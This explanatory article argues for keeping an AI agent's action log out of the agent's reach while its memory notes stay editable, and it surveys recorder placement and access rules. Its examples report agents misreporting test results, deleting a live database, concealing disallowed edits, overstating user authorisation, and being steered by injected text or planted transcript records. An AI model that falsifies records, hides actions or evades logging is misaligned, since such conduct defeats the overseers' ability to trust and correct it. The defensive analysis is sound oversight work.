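# Keeping an AI agent's action log separate from the memory it can edit

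## The rule and the two stores it separates

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Besides replying with text, it can ask to run a shell command, send an email or query a database. Ordinary software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. One job may take hundreds of these steps and last for days. Along the way, the agent writes notes for its own later use, and a record of its actions builds up. Under a design rule for long-running agents, the notes and the record belong in separate places. The agent may freely revise and delete its notes, but other software writes the record and stores it where the agent cannot change it.

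Engineers call the software around the model a harness. Anthropic's January 2026 post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The harness usually keeps a transcript of each session, which includes the model's output, its tool calls and their results. The transcript therefore mixes the model's claims with records of what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

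Agents keep notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job outgrows the window, older material drops out or is reduced to a summary, and a new session may start with none of it. The memory tool that Anthropic described in September 2025 gives the model a directory of files that persists between conversations. The model can create, overwrite, rename and delete these files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company automatically adds a standing instruction to the prompt to keep the directory up to date and organised.

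Such a store is meant to be revised. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and rewrites an agent's memories, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store without the duplicates and stale entries, leaving the old one intact.

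### A migration in eight actions

An invented case will serve from here on. An operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) asks a coding agent to move a company's customer database to a new table layout. The agent takes eight actions:

1. It reads the current table layout.
2. It makes a backup of the database.
3. It writes a migration script.
4. It runs the script on a test copy.
5. It runs the test suite, which exits with an error.
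6. It edits one line of the script.
7. It runs the script on the live database.
8. It writes in its notes: "migration done, all tests pass".

The first half of the note is true, but the second half is false because the only test run failed and the agent never repeated it after the edit. The model may have misread the output, lost it when the context window filled up, or written down what it expected to happen. Whatever the cause, a fresh session of the same agent may well open the notes the next morning, read that all tests pass, and delete the backup to save space.

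Under the rule, the note stays where it is, and the agent may correct, shorten or delete it. A separate component, the recorder, has written eight entries to an action log. The fifth contains the command that started the tests and its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends (zero for success, here a 1). The agent has no tool, file permission or password that would let it alter that entry. The rule also requires anyone who needs to know whether the tests passed to check the log, not the notes. If the operator's dashboard still bases its green tick on the notes, the log gives no protection until somebody opens it.

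Whether an ordinary transcript satisfies the rule depends on where the harness keeps it. If the coding agent's shell can write to that folder, the agent can edit the transcript just as it can edit its notes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log to a simple JSON text file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. It proposes giving write access only to the runtime, the software that runs the agent.

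Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps the two stores separate. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a first version in which the session record, the harness and the sandbox (the environment where the model runs code and edits files) shared one container. In the later version, the session record is an append-only log outside both the harness and the sandbox, while the memory tool still lets the model write its own files. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* specifies that the log records every model call, tool call and result. The engineers made the change for reasons other than audit. When a container failed, the session was lost with it, and model-generated code ran next to credentials it could steal. The service is therefore good evidence that a commercial product can maintain both stores, but weaker evidence about how well its log would resist deliberate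 falsification.

### What "cannot edit" can mean

Several terms describe how strongly a log resists change, and product descriptions often run them together.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or removed. Linux offers this as a file attribute, but an administrator can switch it off, so it restrains an agent only if the agent lacks administrator rights. Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted for a set period or, on a recordable disc, permanently. A USB drive with a write-protect switch is not write-once, because someone can flip the switch back.

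A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If anyone changes the exit code in the fifth entry from 1 to 0, the entry's hash changes, and a person who kept the old hash can detect the change.

A tamper-evident log makes changes to past entries detectable but doesn't necessarily prevent them. Nobody could change a tamper-proof log at all, but few careful designers promise one, since a person with physical control of a disk can at least destroy it. If a tamper-evident log fails its check, the operator knows that someone altered the history of the migration but may not be able to tell from the log what the original history was.

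A reader wants the log to have integrity and completeness. Integrity means that the entries have not changed since the recorder wrote them, and completeness means that every action of the relevant kind has an entry. A log can have integrity without being complete. If the agent ran its tests through a channel that the recorder does not monitor, the log would hold seven genuine entries and no record of a failed test.

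Completeness also depends on specifying which actions the log is meant to record. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating component accepts or declines proposals from several subagents. Only that component writes to the log. Each of its decisions on whether to change the system's shared state produces exactly one entry, and the guarantee covers only those decisions.

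### Audit records in security engineering

The half of the rule that concerns the log is much older than language models. Administrators of shared computers have long known that intruders and dishonest colleagues will try to remove evidence of their actions from the logs. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) whose fifth revision dates from 2020, addresses this in control AU-9. The control requires an organisation to protect audit information, and the tools that produce it, from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when someone detects a breach of that protection.

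An organisation can make the basic control stricter by adding any of seven enhancements. One is to write audit records to hardware-enforced write-once media. Another is to store them on a physically different system from the one under audit, so that an attacker who takes over the audited system does not also get the records. A third is to run a different operating system on the machine that holds the records, because a single vulnerability might otherwise expose both systems. The other four are cryptographic protection, read-only access for some privileged users, approval by two people before anyone moves or deletes records, and a limit on who may manage the logging.

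NIST's reason for that limit applies closely to agents. Privileged users who are being audited may stop the logging or modify the records. The coding agent in the example is in the same position because it has a shell and a database password, and the audit covers what it does with them. AU-9 covers the agent as written, provided the organisation counts it as a privileged user and not as part of the trusted infrastructure.

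Later systems made detection much stronger. *Right to History* (2026) proposes logging what agents do on a computer in the same way that Certificate Transparency publicly logs the certificates that vouch for websites. The paper claims to be the first to apply the scheme at that level. If that is correct, the idea did not move from certificates to agents until February 2026.

AU-9 covers nothing like the agent's notes, though. A payroll program doesn't keep running notes on its own work to consult before its next step, so AU-9 needed to cover only one store.

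### DeChant's ban on self-editing

The question of an agent's own memory came up separately, among researchers who wanted agents to remember more. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, considered what would follow if agents gained episodic memory, the psychologists' term for memory of particular events in which one took part. He proposed four principles:

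1. Users should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add or delete memories.
3. Memories should have a format that lets users isolate them and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit the memories.

The fourth is strict: "An AI agent should not be able to add, delete, or change its memories." DeChant grants that forming a memory involves some editing, but he wants memories to remain accurate and uncorrupted. He supports the ban with an argument about rewards.

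Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns reward more frequent. If the reward depends on a measure of performance that the agent reports from its own memory, the agent can increase its reward either by acting better or by altering its memory of how it acted. Altering the memory may be easier. In the migration example, fixing the failed test might take an hour, while writing "all tests pass" takes one line. Training reinforces whichever method earns reward, so it could teach the agent to alter its memory. This would be a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

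DeChant offers this as reasoning and reports no experiment, and he acknowledges that many of the risks he describes had not yet appeared in deployed models. The argument also holds only if the reward depends on what the agent reports from memory. If the training system instead reads the exit code from a log the agent cannot edit, a false note brings no reward by itself. The argument therefore equally supports banning memory edits and changing what the evaluator reads. The two-store rule lets the agent edit its memory and has the evaluator read the log.

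He also concedes that the fourth principle, which restricts agents, is in "some tension" with the second, which empowers users. The two appear compatible, but user edits can undermine the reason for banning agents' edits. DeChant wants users to be able to delete memories to protect privacy or trade secrets, and to insert memories of events the agent never experienced, for instance as warnings against a bad course of action. A store edited in this way may guide an agent very well, but it is no longer an accurate history. Yet he also suggests episodic memory as one way to log an agent's activity, which would require the same store to both guide the agent and provide a record of what it did.

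### What each position gives up

The two-store rule divides those jobs. It applies DeChant's fourth principle to the action log and lifts it from the notes, on the ground that the notes are no longer evidence of anything except what the agent wrote. Users can then prune or plant notes without falsifying the record of events. (Their wish to remove personal data from the log itself is a harder matter.)

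The action log and the editable memory differ in mutability, which is the term *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses for whether a stored item can be revised or replaced, or is locked. The paper surveys agents that carry stored information from one session to the next, and it treats audit records as a kind of stored state distinct from retrievable memory. The 435 works coded for the survey concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it, so the choice between one store and two has been studied less than how to help agents remember.

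A full ban on self-editing prevents the agent from cleaning up its memory. Ding and colleagues describe how an old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired. Under the ban, the agent that wrote "all tests pass" could not strike out the line after discovering its mistake. A user would have to do it, and no user will do that for a job with thousands of notes. Memory tools that rely on the model to maintain its own notes, such as Anthropic's, would need someone else to do that work.

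The two-store rule has a different weakness. It leaves the notes unprotected, and the agent acts on its notes. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) points out that altering an agent's memory of past decisions can easily influence what it does next, so its design puts long-term memory itself in a protected, append-only store. In the migration example, a perfect action log does not stop the next session from reading the false note and deleting the backup. It only lets the operator establish afterwards that the tests had failed. Someone or something has to check the log before the deletion to prevent it. This weakness seems acceptable where notes need frequent correction, but less so where one wrong note can trigger an irreversible action.

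A third design uses a single store. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend and improve themselves, the log is the agent's only memory of its sessions. One component, the sequencer, appends numbered and timestamped records, and the harness goes through those records to construct what the model sees. Since there are no separate notes about the session, none can become inconsistent with the log. But a mistake can only be corrected by adding another record. The mistaken record stays in the log permanently, so the harness has to select each time how much of it to show the model.

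## What goes wrong when an agent keeps its own record

The false note in the migration example could have come about in several ways, and a log that copes with one of them may fail against another. Before choosing any storage or cryptography, an operator has to decide whom the record must withstand. Five cases cover most of the possibilities:

- The agent makes an honest mistake in its notes.
- Text that the agent reads misleads it.
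- The agent misreports its work, or alters records of it, to its own advantage.
- The harness records events wrongly, through a fault or by design.
- The operator has something to hide.

The list is ordered from the least demanding case to the most. A reader can still trust all the other software and everyone involved if the agent has only made a mistake, but can trust almost nothing the operator runs if the operator is dishonest.

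### An honest mistake in the notes

Suppose the agent misreads the test output and, with no intent to deceive, notes that a failed test passed. The transcript still contains the failure. The harm comes later, when the agent relies on its note without checking the transcript.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found this pattern in agents that use Reflexion, a 2023 method for learning from failure. After each failed attempt, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and it reads its stored reflections before trying again. The model never changes, so the agent can learn only from these reflections.

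Most of the study uses existing logs. In them an old model, gpt-3.5-turbo, attempts household tasks in 134 environments of ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, with up to 15 trials in each. The simulator states the task afresh at the start of every trial, and at the end the agent learns only whether it succeeded. In 50 environments the agent needed at least one reflection. For each of these, the authors calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate:

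rate = (reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) ÷ (all reflections − 1)

The score subtracts one from the number of reflections because the first has nothing to copy. A reflection counts as a near-copy if a string-matching program rates its similarity to an earlier one at 0.85 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that wrote eleven reflections, six of them near-copies, would score 0.6. The authors call an environment frozen if it scores 0.5 or above, because the notes have largely stopped changing. Sixteen of the 50 environments met that threshold.

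The authors then checked whether the 121 reflections in those sixteen environments named the task's object, and none did. In one environment, the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent kept following its notes even though it received the correct task at the start of each trial.

Checking whether a reflection names the object is a crude test, since a reflection could diagnose a failure correctly without mentioning the mug. But naming a tomato instead of the mug is plainly an error.

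To test whether the notes did harm, the authors reran the sixteen environments, wiping the memory before each trial. Two environments that had taken seven and eight trials with the notes now took one trial each. The agent failed the other fourteen within the ten-trial limit, which the authors attributed to the model's limited ability. On this evidence, the notes were clearly harmful in two of the sixteen environments.

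Next, the authors changed where the reflections got their facts. A program searched the trajectory (the sequence of actions and the simulator's responses) for every action that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and every action the agent had repeated, and added these to the reflection prompt. The agent still wrote the reflection in its own words. The share of reflections naming the correct object rose from 0 to 86 percent (134 of 156), the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the sixteen environments.

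The new prompt also opened with a description of the task, which may account for part of the rise from 0 to 86 percent. The number of solved environments is harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about its baseline. It reports that frozen environments took 7.6 trials on average to solve, but later counts none of the sixteen as solved within ten trials. The models are also old. With gpt-4o-mini, a somewhat newer model, the original method produced reflections that always named the correct object, but the agent solved only two environments and its repetition rate was still 0.53. Current models may rarely mistake a mug for a tomato, but that would not show whether they also stop repeating a wrong diagnosis.

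Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that tells an agent only that it failed, because the agent then has to guess why and stores the guess. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems where tests identify the exact check that failed, 4 of 23 problems had frozen notes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with pass-or-fail feedback, 55 of 67 tasks did. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that feedback is the cause. When a program extracted the failures, the agent solved two of the four HumanEval problems with frozen notes, the same number as before.

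The experiment is useful for the two-store rule because the notes improved when they drew on a record the agent hadn't written. It didn't require tamper-evidence, because the agent wasn't trying to change the trajectory. An ordinary transcript is enough to correct an honest mistake, provided that it survives and someone or something consults it. An agent told to free up disk space might delete a folder of old transcripts in good faith, which is a reason to keep them out of its reach even when nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

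### The Replit deletion

It is often hard to tell from the outside whether an agent's false statement was a mistake. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform where users build software with plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the running system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

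When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, and then that "the rollback did work". According to Fortune, he concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) takes the first, harsher view in its title, but the published accounts don't establish which explanation is correct.

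Accounts of the deletion don't entirely agree either. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database and found it wrong. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but a model's later explanation of its own conduct is more generated text, and is no better as evidence when it is a confession than when it is a denial.

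An action log would have shown which commands the agent ran and when. It would not have shown whether a usable backup existed, which was Lemkin's most urgent question, because a log of the agent's actions doesn't record the state of the database platform. He had to check with the platform or try the rollback, as he did. The fixes Fortune lists are automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These limit the damage an agent can do but don't address how its actions are recorded.

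### An agent misled by text it has read

A model receives its instructions, the web pages it reads and the output of its tools as text in a single input. Someone who plants an instruction in a document can therefore sometimes get the agent to follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Text can also mislead an agent without anyone intending it. In the migration example, the code might contain an outdated comment saying that one test always fails and should be ignored. The agent reads the comment, ignores the failure and writes "all tests pass".

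Such text can last much longer when an agent saves it in its notes. Many agents compact their memory when it grows too large, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that tool errors and injected data may persist through that step and influence the agent later. The researchers also tested whether a malicious add-on could write directly to the memory of four open-source assistants. The add-on could do so on three, and the test did not apply to the fourth.

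In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, text that the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file didn't get rid of the text, because the session transcript already held a copy. An operator cleaning up after a misled agent would have to check both the memory file and the transcript.

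A separate action log preserves what a misled agent did, but even an intact log can contain false information. When Li and colleagues made a tool return a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. An accurate log of those tool calls would contain the false time. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock.

The log may also leave out the reason for an action. If it records only that the agent deleted a backup, an investigator can't tell whether the agent acted on the user's request, its own note or a sentence on a web page. Li and colleagues say that agents still need more protections, including a link from each action to the input that caused it.

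Planted text could also direct the agent to tamper with its records. The agent would have the same tools and permissions as if it were acting on its own account, so the recorder would face the same attack. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* treats the model as completely untrusted, much as a company's security team plans for employees who will fall for a phishing email. An operator who takes that view can decide what to keep out of the agent's reach without first working out its motives.

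### An agent that misreports its work or alters the record

DeChant argues that training can reward a false memory, which is one reason to expect this behaviour. Developers have now reported cases of it, mostly in system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe how they tested a model and what they found.

In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions during internal testing. In one case, the model took steps to keep unauthorised edits out of a project's change history. An early version also claimed to have completed work it had not done. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

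Anthropic found patterns in the model's internal activity during these episodes that it associates with concealment, and it takes them as a sign that the earlier versions were aware of the deception. It is also fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no separate goal. If that is right, an agent with no long-term plan may still falsify a record because an honest one would expose a forbidden shortcut.

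The company estimated the frequency with an automated system that scanned transcripts and found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million of those from Claude Code. That count depends on transcripts that the model has not altered, and it can't include a cover-up that left no trace in them. According to the same card, a 24-hour round of safety testing before the company allowed general internal use missed the most concerning behaviour. That behaviour emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. An operator therefore can't rely on tests before release to show that an agent will leave its records alone.

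Later models seem to misreport less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, rates it less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Monitoring still caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and some related behaviour made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A log that contains only tool calls can't expose a false claim about authorisation, because the evidence is in what the user wrote.

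Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites figures from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 that show a larger improvement. The rate of dishonest summaries of coding work is 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such a high rate for the older model suggests that the test provokes the behaviour, so the figures are probably more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often it happens in ordinary work.

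The behaviour is rare, but current agents often have the opportunity for it. Li and colleagues compare agents with operating systems, the software that controls a computer's files, memory and running programs. Operating systems reserve "Ring 0", the most privileged level at which a processor runs code, for their own core. Li and colleagues complain that whatever an agent's model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

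They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems and looked for the counterpart of each in agents:

- 65 mechanisms were missing.
- 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model following an instruction, or on a check that the agent could get round by another route.
- 14 existed but behaved differently.
- 11 worked in essentially the same way.

An operating system's kernel writes the audit trail, and the programs under audit cannot change it. But an agent's transcript sits in files that the agent's own tools can modify. With approval checks switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI could not, but only because an unrelated filter rejected the command. Nothing protected the file itself. Codex CLI can also have a second model approve or block actions, but it stores that model's verdicts in a file the agent can write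 to, so the record of approvals is at the same risk.

When a user resumed a saved session, all three products accepted a planted record as a message from the user, in all eight runs of each. An altered transcript can therefore both mislead a person who reads it as evidence and steer the agent that loads it as memory.

The count of 65 is less well supported than the result about transcripts. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the authors relied on their analysis of documentation and design. Their experiments covered 25 mechanisms on particular versions of three products, with one model running unattended. Sixteen results matched the earlier analysis, seven refined it, and two changed a verdict from missing to partly present. The experiments tested whether a boundary existed, not how often agents cross it. Even if an agent that can rewrite its transcript never does, the record's safety still depends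 on the agent's behavior.

General-purpose assistants did no better. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that most of them write to an unprotected JSON file. It also tested whether an attacker who could only send the agent messages, with no access to the computer, could tamper with the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, and it succeeded against every agent except Nanobot. IronClaw failed even though its developers made security a primary goal. NemoClaw also failed, although it runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, because a sandbox keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer but doesn't protect a log stored inside it.

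Moving the log out of the agent's reach stops the agent from altering it and gives a reader something to check false reports against. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may claim to have run a command that it never ran. This kind of false report is harder to check than others, because the evidence against it is a missing entry, which proves nothing unless the log is complete. If the migration agent had written "ran the tests again, all pass", the operator could reject the claim only by knowing that every test run leaves an entry.

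### A faulty or dishonest harness

In most agents the harness writes the transcript, so an error in the harness becomes an error in the record. Li and colleagues found that when the agent in Claude Code stopped a background task, the harness reported success and removed the task from its list while the underlying process kept running. In the migration example, the operator might order the script on the live database to be stopped, find an entry confirming that it had stopped, and not realise that it was still changing customer records. The agent honestly reported the harness's output and nobody altered the entry, so tamper-evident storage would preserve the error without flagging it.

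A harness can also misidentify the author of a message. Agents sometimes delegate work to sub-agents, and the harness labels each sub-agent's report with the sender's name. Li and colleagues could not distinguish a false label written by a sub-agent in Codex CLI from a real one. A log that copied those labels might attribute a statement to the wrong agent.

An attacker can cause similar errors on purpose. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a malicious add-on may replace a trusted tool with a compromised one, so the agent runs compromised code when it calls the tool by its usual name. A harness that logs only the name would then record an ordinary action. The paper also notes that in many of these assistants the model, tools, memory and file access all run at the same level of trust, so there is little to stop a compromised part from affecting the others.

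The harness's supplier may have its own reasons to distort the record. A vendor that charges for each completed task, for instance, would earn more from a harness that logs doubtful results as completions. The record would then be wrong even if the agent were honest and unable to edit the log.

Checking a harness takes a second source that doesn't depend on it. In the migration example, the database server can keep its own list of the commands it received, and the operating system can report which processes are still running. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* used a monitor in the core of the operating system to detect the effects of attacks directly, rather than relying on the agent's reply, partly because the agent might undo those effects before anyone looked. Such a monitor can record that a process wrote to a file, but generally not which instruction led the agent to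 do so, so it supplements the harness's record rather than replaces it.

### An operator with something to hide

Suppose the migration destroys customer records and the customers demand to know whether the tests passed. The operator runs the harness, the recorder and the storage, and has the administrator passwords for all three. It could change the recorded exit code from 1 to 0, delete the entry, or create a new log and present it as the original. Keeping the log away from the agent doesn't prevent this. Hashes would reveal the change only if someone other than the operator had kept the original hashes, because the operator can calculate new ones to match the altered entries.

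An outside party can be useful even when the operator is honest. After three cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reviewed its transcripts but missed a set in which the models had also had internet access. It found the set in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

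The company discovered and published this oversight itself, so it is not an example of concealment. It does show that preparing records for an outsider can uncover neglected ones. But METR could examine only what it received, and if the company had not found the missing set, METR might not have been able to tell from the remaining transcripts that any were missing. To notice such a gap, an outside party needs its own evidence of how many records should exist, and it needs that evidence before the operator has a reason to hide any.

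Even then, the outsider can only detect changes made after a certain point. If the operator falsifies an entry before the outsider receives anything, the false entry will pass every later check for alteration. The log alone won't show that the entry is false, but independent records from a bank, a customer or a cloud provider may.

A company that keeps the log only to debug its own agents has little reason to guard against its own tampering, and involving an outside party adds cost and another place where sensitive data might leak. An outside party becomes worthwhile when the operator has to use the log to convince someone with no reason to take its word, such as a court, a regulator or an injured customer. If several cases apply at once, the design has to meet the most demanding one.

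| Whom or what the record must withstand | A log the agent cannot edit | A recorder outside the harness | A party outside the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake in the notes | Enough, if someone checks the log before acting on the notes | Not needed | Not needed |
| An agent misled by text | Preserves what the agent did, but does not prevent the action | Needed if the agent can reach the harness or act without passing through it | Not needed |
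| An agent that misreports or alters records | Enough for actions that the recorder captures | Needed if the agent can reach the harness or act without passing through it | Not needed |
| A faulty or dishonest harness | Not enough | Needed | Needed only if the operator is also under suspicion |
| An operator with something to hide | Not enough | Not enough while the operator controls the recorder | Needed, from before the dispute begins |

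## Recording actions where the agent cannot reach

Tamper-evident storage preserves a recorder's omissions and errors along with its accurate entries, so who writes the log matters more than where it is kept. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre identifies audit trail integrity as a gap and calls for logging that resists tampering by agent systems.

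An action passes through several pieces of software. The model's reply travels over a network to the harness, the harness starts a tool, sometimes through a gateway, and the operating system carries out the tool's requests. An operator can put a recorder at any of these points, and each recorder captures a different part of what happened.

### Five places for the recorder

The simplest recorder is a tool that the agent calls to report its actions. It is easy to build, and the agent can attach its reasons to each entry. But it records only what the agent reports, so the agent can leave out an action by not calling the tool. In the migration example, the agent that wrote "all tests pass" in its notes would probably have logged the same claim through the tool, and append-only storage would have kept the false report permanently. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests agent systems for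 breaches of their permissions. It uses logs that the agents cannot manipulate, covering tool calls, resource access and messages, and snapshots of the environment from before and after each run. It does not use self-reports as evidence.

The harness is a better place to record actions because the agent's ordinary tool calls pass through it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a wrapper around the code that runs tools. The wrapper writes an entry before the harness applies a change, and the model needs no modification. If the harness crashed halfway through the live migration, that entry would show that the script had started, whereas a harness that logs only afterwards might leave no trace of the most damaging action. The first entry can't contain the result, so the recorder has to add another when the command ends.

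The harness does not record what happens inside a tool call. It logs running the migration script on the live database as one command, but the script may change thousands of customer records. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape logging at this level. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), such a log may omit the operations of scripts that the agent generates, compiled programs and any further programs that these start. The agent may also be able to bypass the recorder altogether, since it can usually stop the harness or change its files if the harness and the agent's shell run under the same user account.

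A gateway is a separate service that receives tool calls and decides whether to allow each one. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts the gateway in the kernel, the operating system's privileged core. The agent cannot access the gateway's memory and can reach the computer's services only through the gateway. After each decision, the gateway logs the time, the agent, the tool, a hash of the arguments, the verdict and the check that produced the verdict. Logging takes 0.73 microseconds per decision. The entries go into a ring buffer, a fixed-size block of memory in which new entries overwrite the oldest ones once it is full, so keeping a permanent log requires copying them elsewhere.

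A log of the gateway's verdicts shows that it permitted a test run, but not whether the tests passed, unless the results also come back through the gateway. The gateway captures only the calls routed through it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected a gateway to two agent products but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, and the models bypassed the gateway by using those tools.

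A proxy between the harness and the model provider copies every request and reply. A model can act only by producing text, so the proxy captures every tool call the model requests, including any that the harness refuses or leaves out of the transcript. It also captures the tool results the harness sends back. The proxy can't verify that the harness ran a command or reported the result correctly. A harness with another route to a model can bypass the proxy, as can a sub-agent that uses a different provider.

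The kernel is at the other end of the chain, and every program has to go through it to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. Zheng and colleagues built a recorder called AgentSight using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. AgentSight follows every process the agent starts and everything those processes start in turn, so a single command no longer hides what the migration script does.

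Because kernel events don't show why a process acted, AgentSight also reads the model's traffic by attaching to the encryption library at the points where the text is still readable. It then matches replies to events by checking which process started which, whether an event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether file names or commands in the reply reappear in the event. In one test, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page containing a hidden prompt to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence as 521 events and merged them into 37. A second model read the result and identified an attack. The recorder slowed three programming jobs by 2.9 percent on average.

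A recorder that follows only the agent's own processes misses work that another process does later. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent set up an hourly job that opened a connection to an attacker. An hour later, the system's scheduler, which the agent had not started, ran the job. A harness log would show the job's creation but not its execution. AgentSight would also miss the execution because it watches only the agent's processes. A recorder that covers the whole computer would capture both events but would not link them to the request that led to them.

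Bao and colleagues solve this by labeling each exchange with the model. When a labeled process writes a file, the file takes on the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs it. In their test, the labels linked the attacker's connection to the original request. The added delay was at most 8 percent. The evidence is two case studies, and the researchers have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should.

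Anyone with administrator rights can switch off a kernel recorder, and the recorder covers only one computer. If the company's database runs on another server, a recorder on the agent's machine captures only a connection and some encrypted data, so the operator needs the database server's own log to find out which customer records changed.

A proxy and a kernel recorder complement each other because the proxy captures the messages between the model and the harness, while the kernel recorder captures what the computer did.

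### Access rules

Even a well-placed recorder is useless if the agent can stop, impersonate or bypass it. Four rules address most of the ways an agent could do this.

The recorder should run as a separate process under an account that the agent cannot use. Processes that share an account can usually stop one another and read one another's files, so a recorder built into the harness is as exposed as the harness is.

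The recorder's credential should let it append entries but not read, change or delete them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its log in a database where the recorder's account can insert rows, and a trigger, a rule the database applies automatically, blocks any change or deletion. The account can also read the log. A stricter design would forbid this, because someone who stole the credential could see what the log had captured and collect any secrets in it. The owner of the database table can still remove the trigger or empty the table, so the owner's password must also be kept out of the agent's reach.

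Even an append-only credential is dangerous if the agent can use it, because the agent could add false entries. In early runs by Dai and colleagues, two recorders shared one database account, and the harness inherited the connection details. The harness could have inserted rows under the name of the recorder meant to check it. None of the harnesses did, but for later runs the researchers gave each recorder an account that could write only under its own name. A test insertion under the wrong name failed.

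The agent should not have access to any signing key. A recorder may sign its entries with a secret key so that readers can verify where the entries came from. An agent can forge entries that pass this check if it can read the key or have the signing service sign text of its choice.

Finally, the agent should have no network route around the gateway or proxy. Dai and colleagues ran harnesses in a Linux network namespace, which gives a group of processes its own set of network connections. The only route out led to the logging proxy, and none of the 84 runs connected any other way. But isolation can break software in unexpected ways. In an earlier trial, one harness could no longer download a list of model settings, so it limited each reply to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) instead of 128,000, and seven runs ended after a single call. The researchers set the limit by hand and repeated the whole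 trial.

An operator also has to decide what happens when the recorder is unavailable. If actions continue without it, an agent could avoid the log by filling the disk or flooding the recorder with requests, but if they stop, a logging fault halts the agent's work. A sensible compromise is to let the agent keep reading files during an outage but block anything it can't undo, such as deleting a backup.

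### An agent with its user's full rights

These rules are easiest to apply on a server the operator set up for the purpose. But coding agents often run on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account, so they can do anything the developer can.

Settings inside the agent's own software give the log little protection. Li and colleagues found that command-line coding agents apply access checks to individual tools, not to the process as a whole. If a developer blocks the file-editing tool from writing to the log folder, the agent can still write there through the shell. Sub-agents inherit the permissions of the agent that started them. Instructions in the prompt are weaker still. By a classic standard, a security check must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof and verifiable, and Li and colleagues found that rules in a prompt meet none of these conditions.

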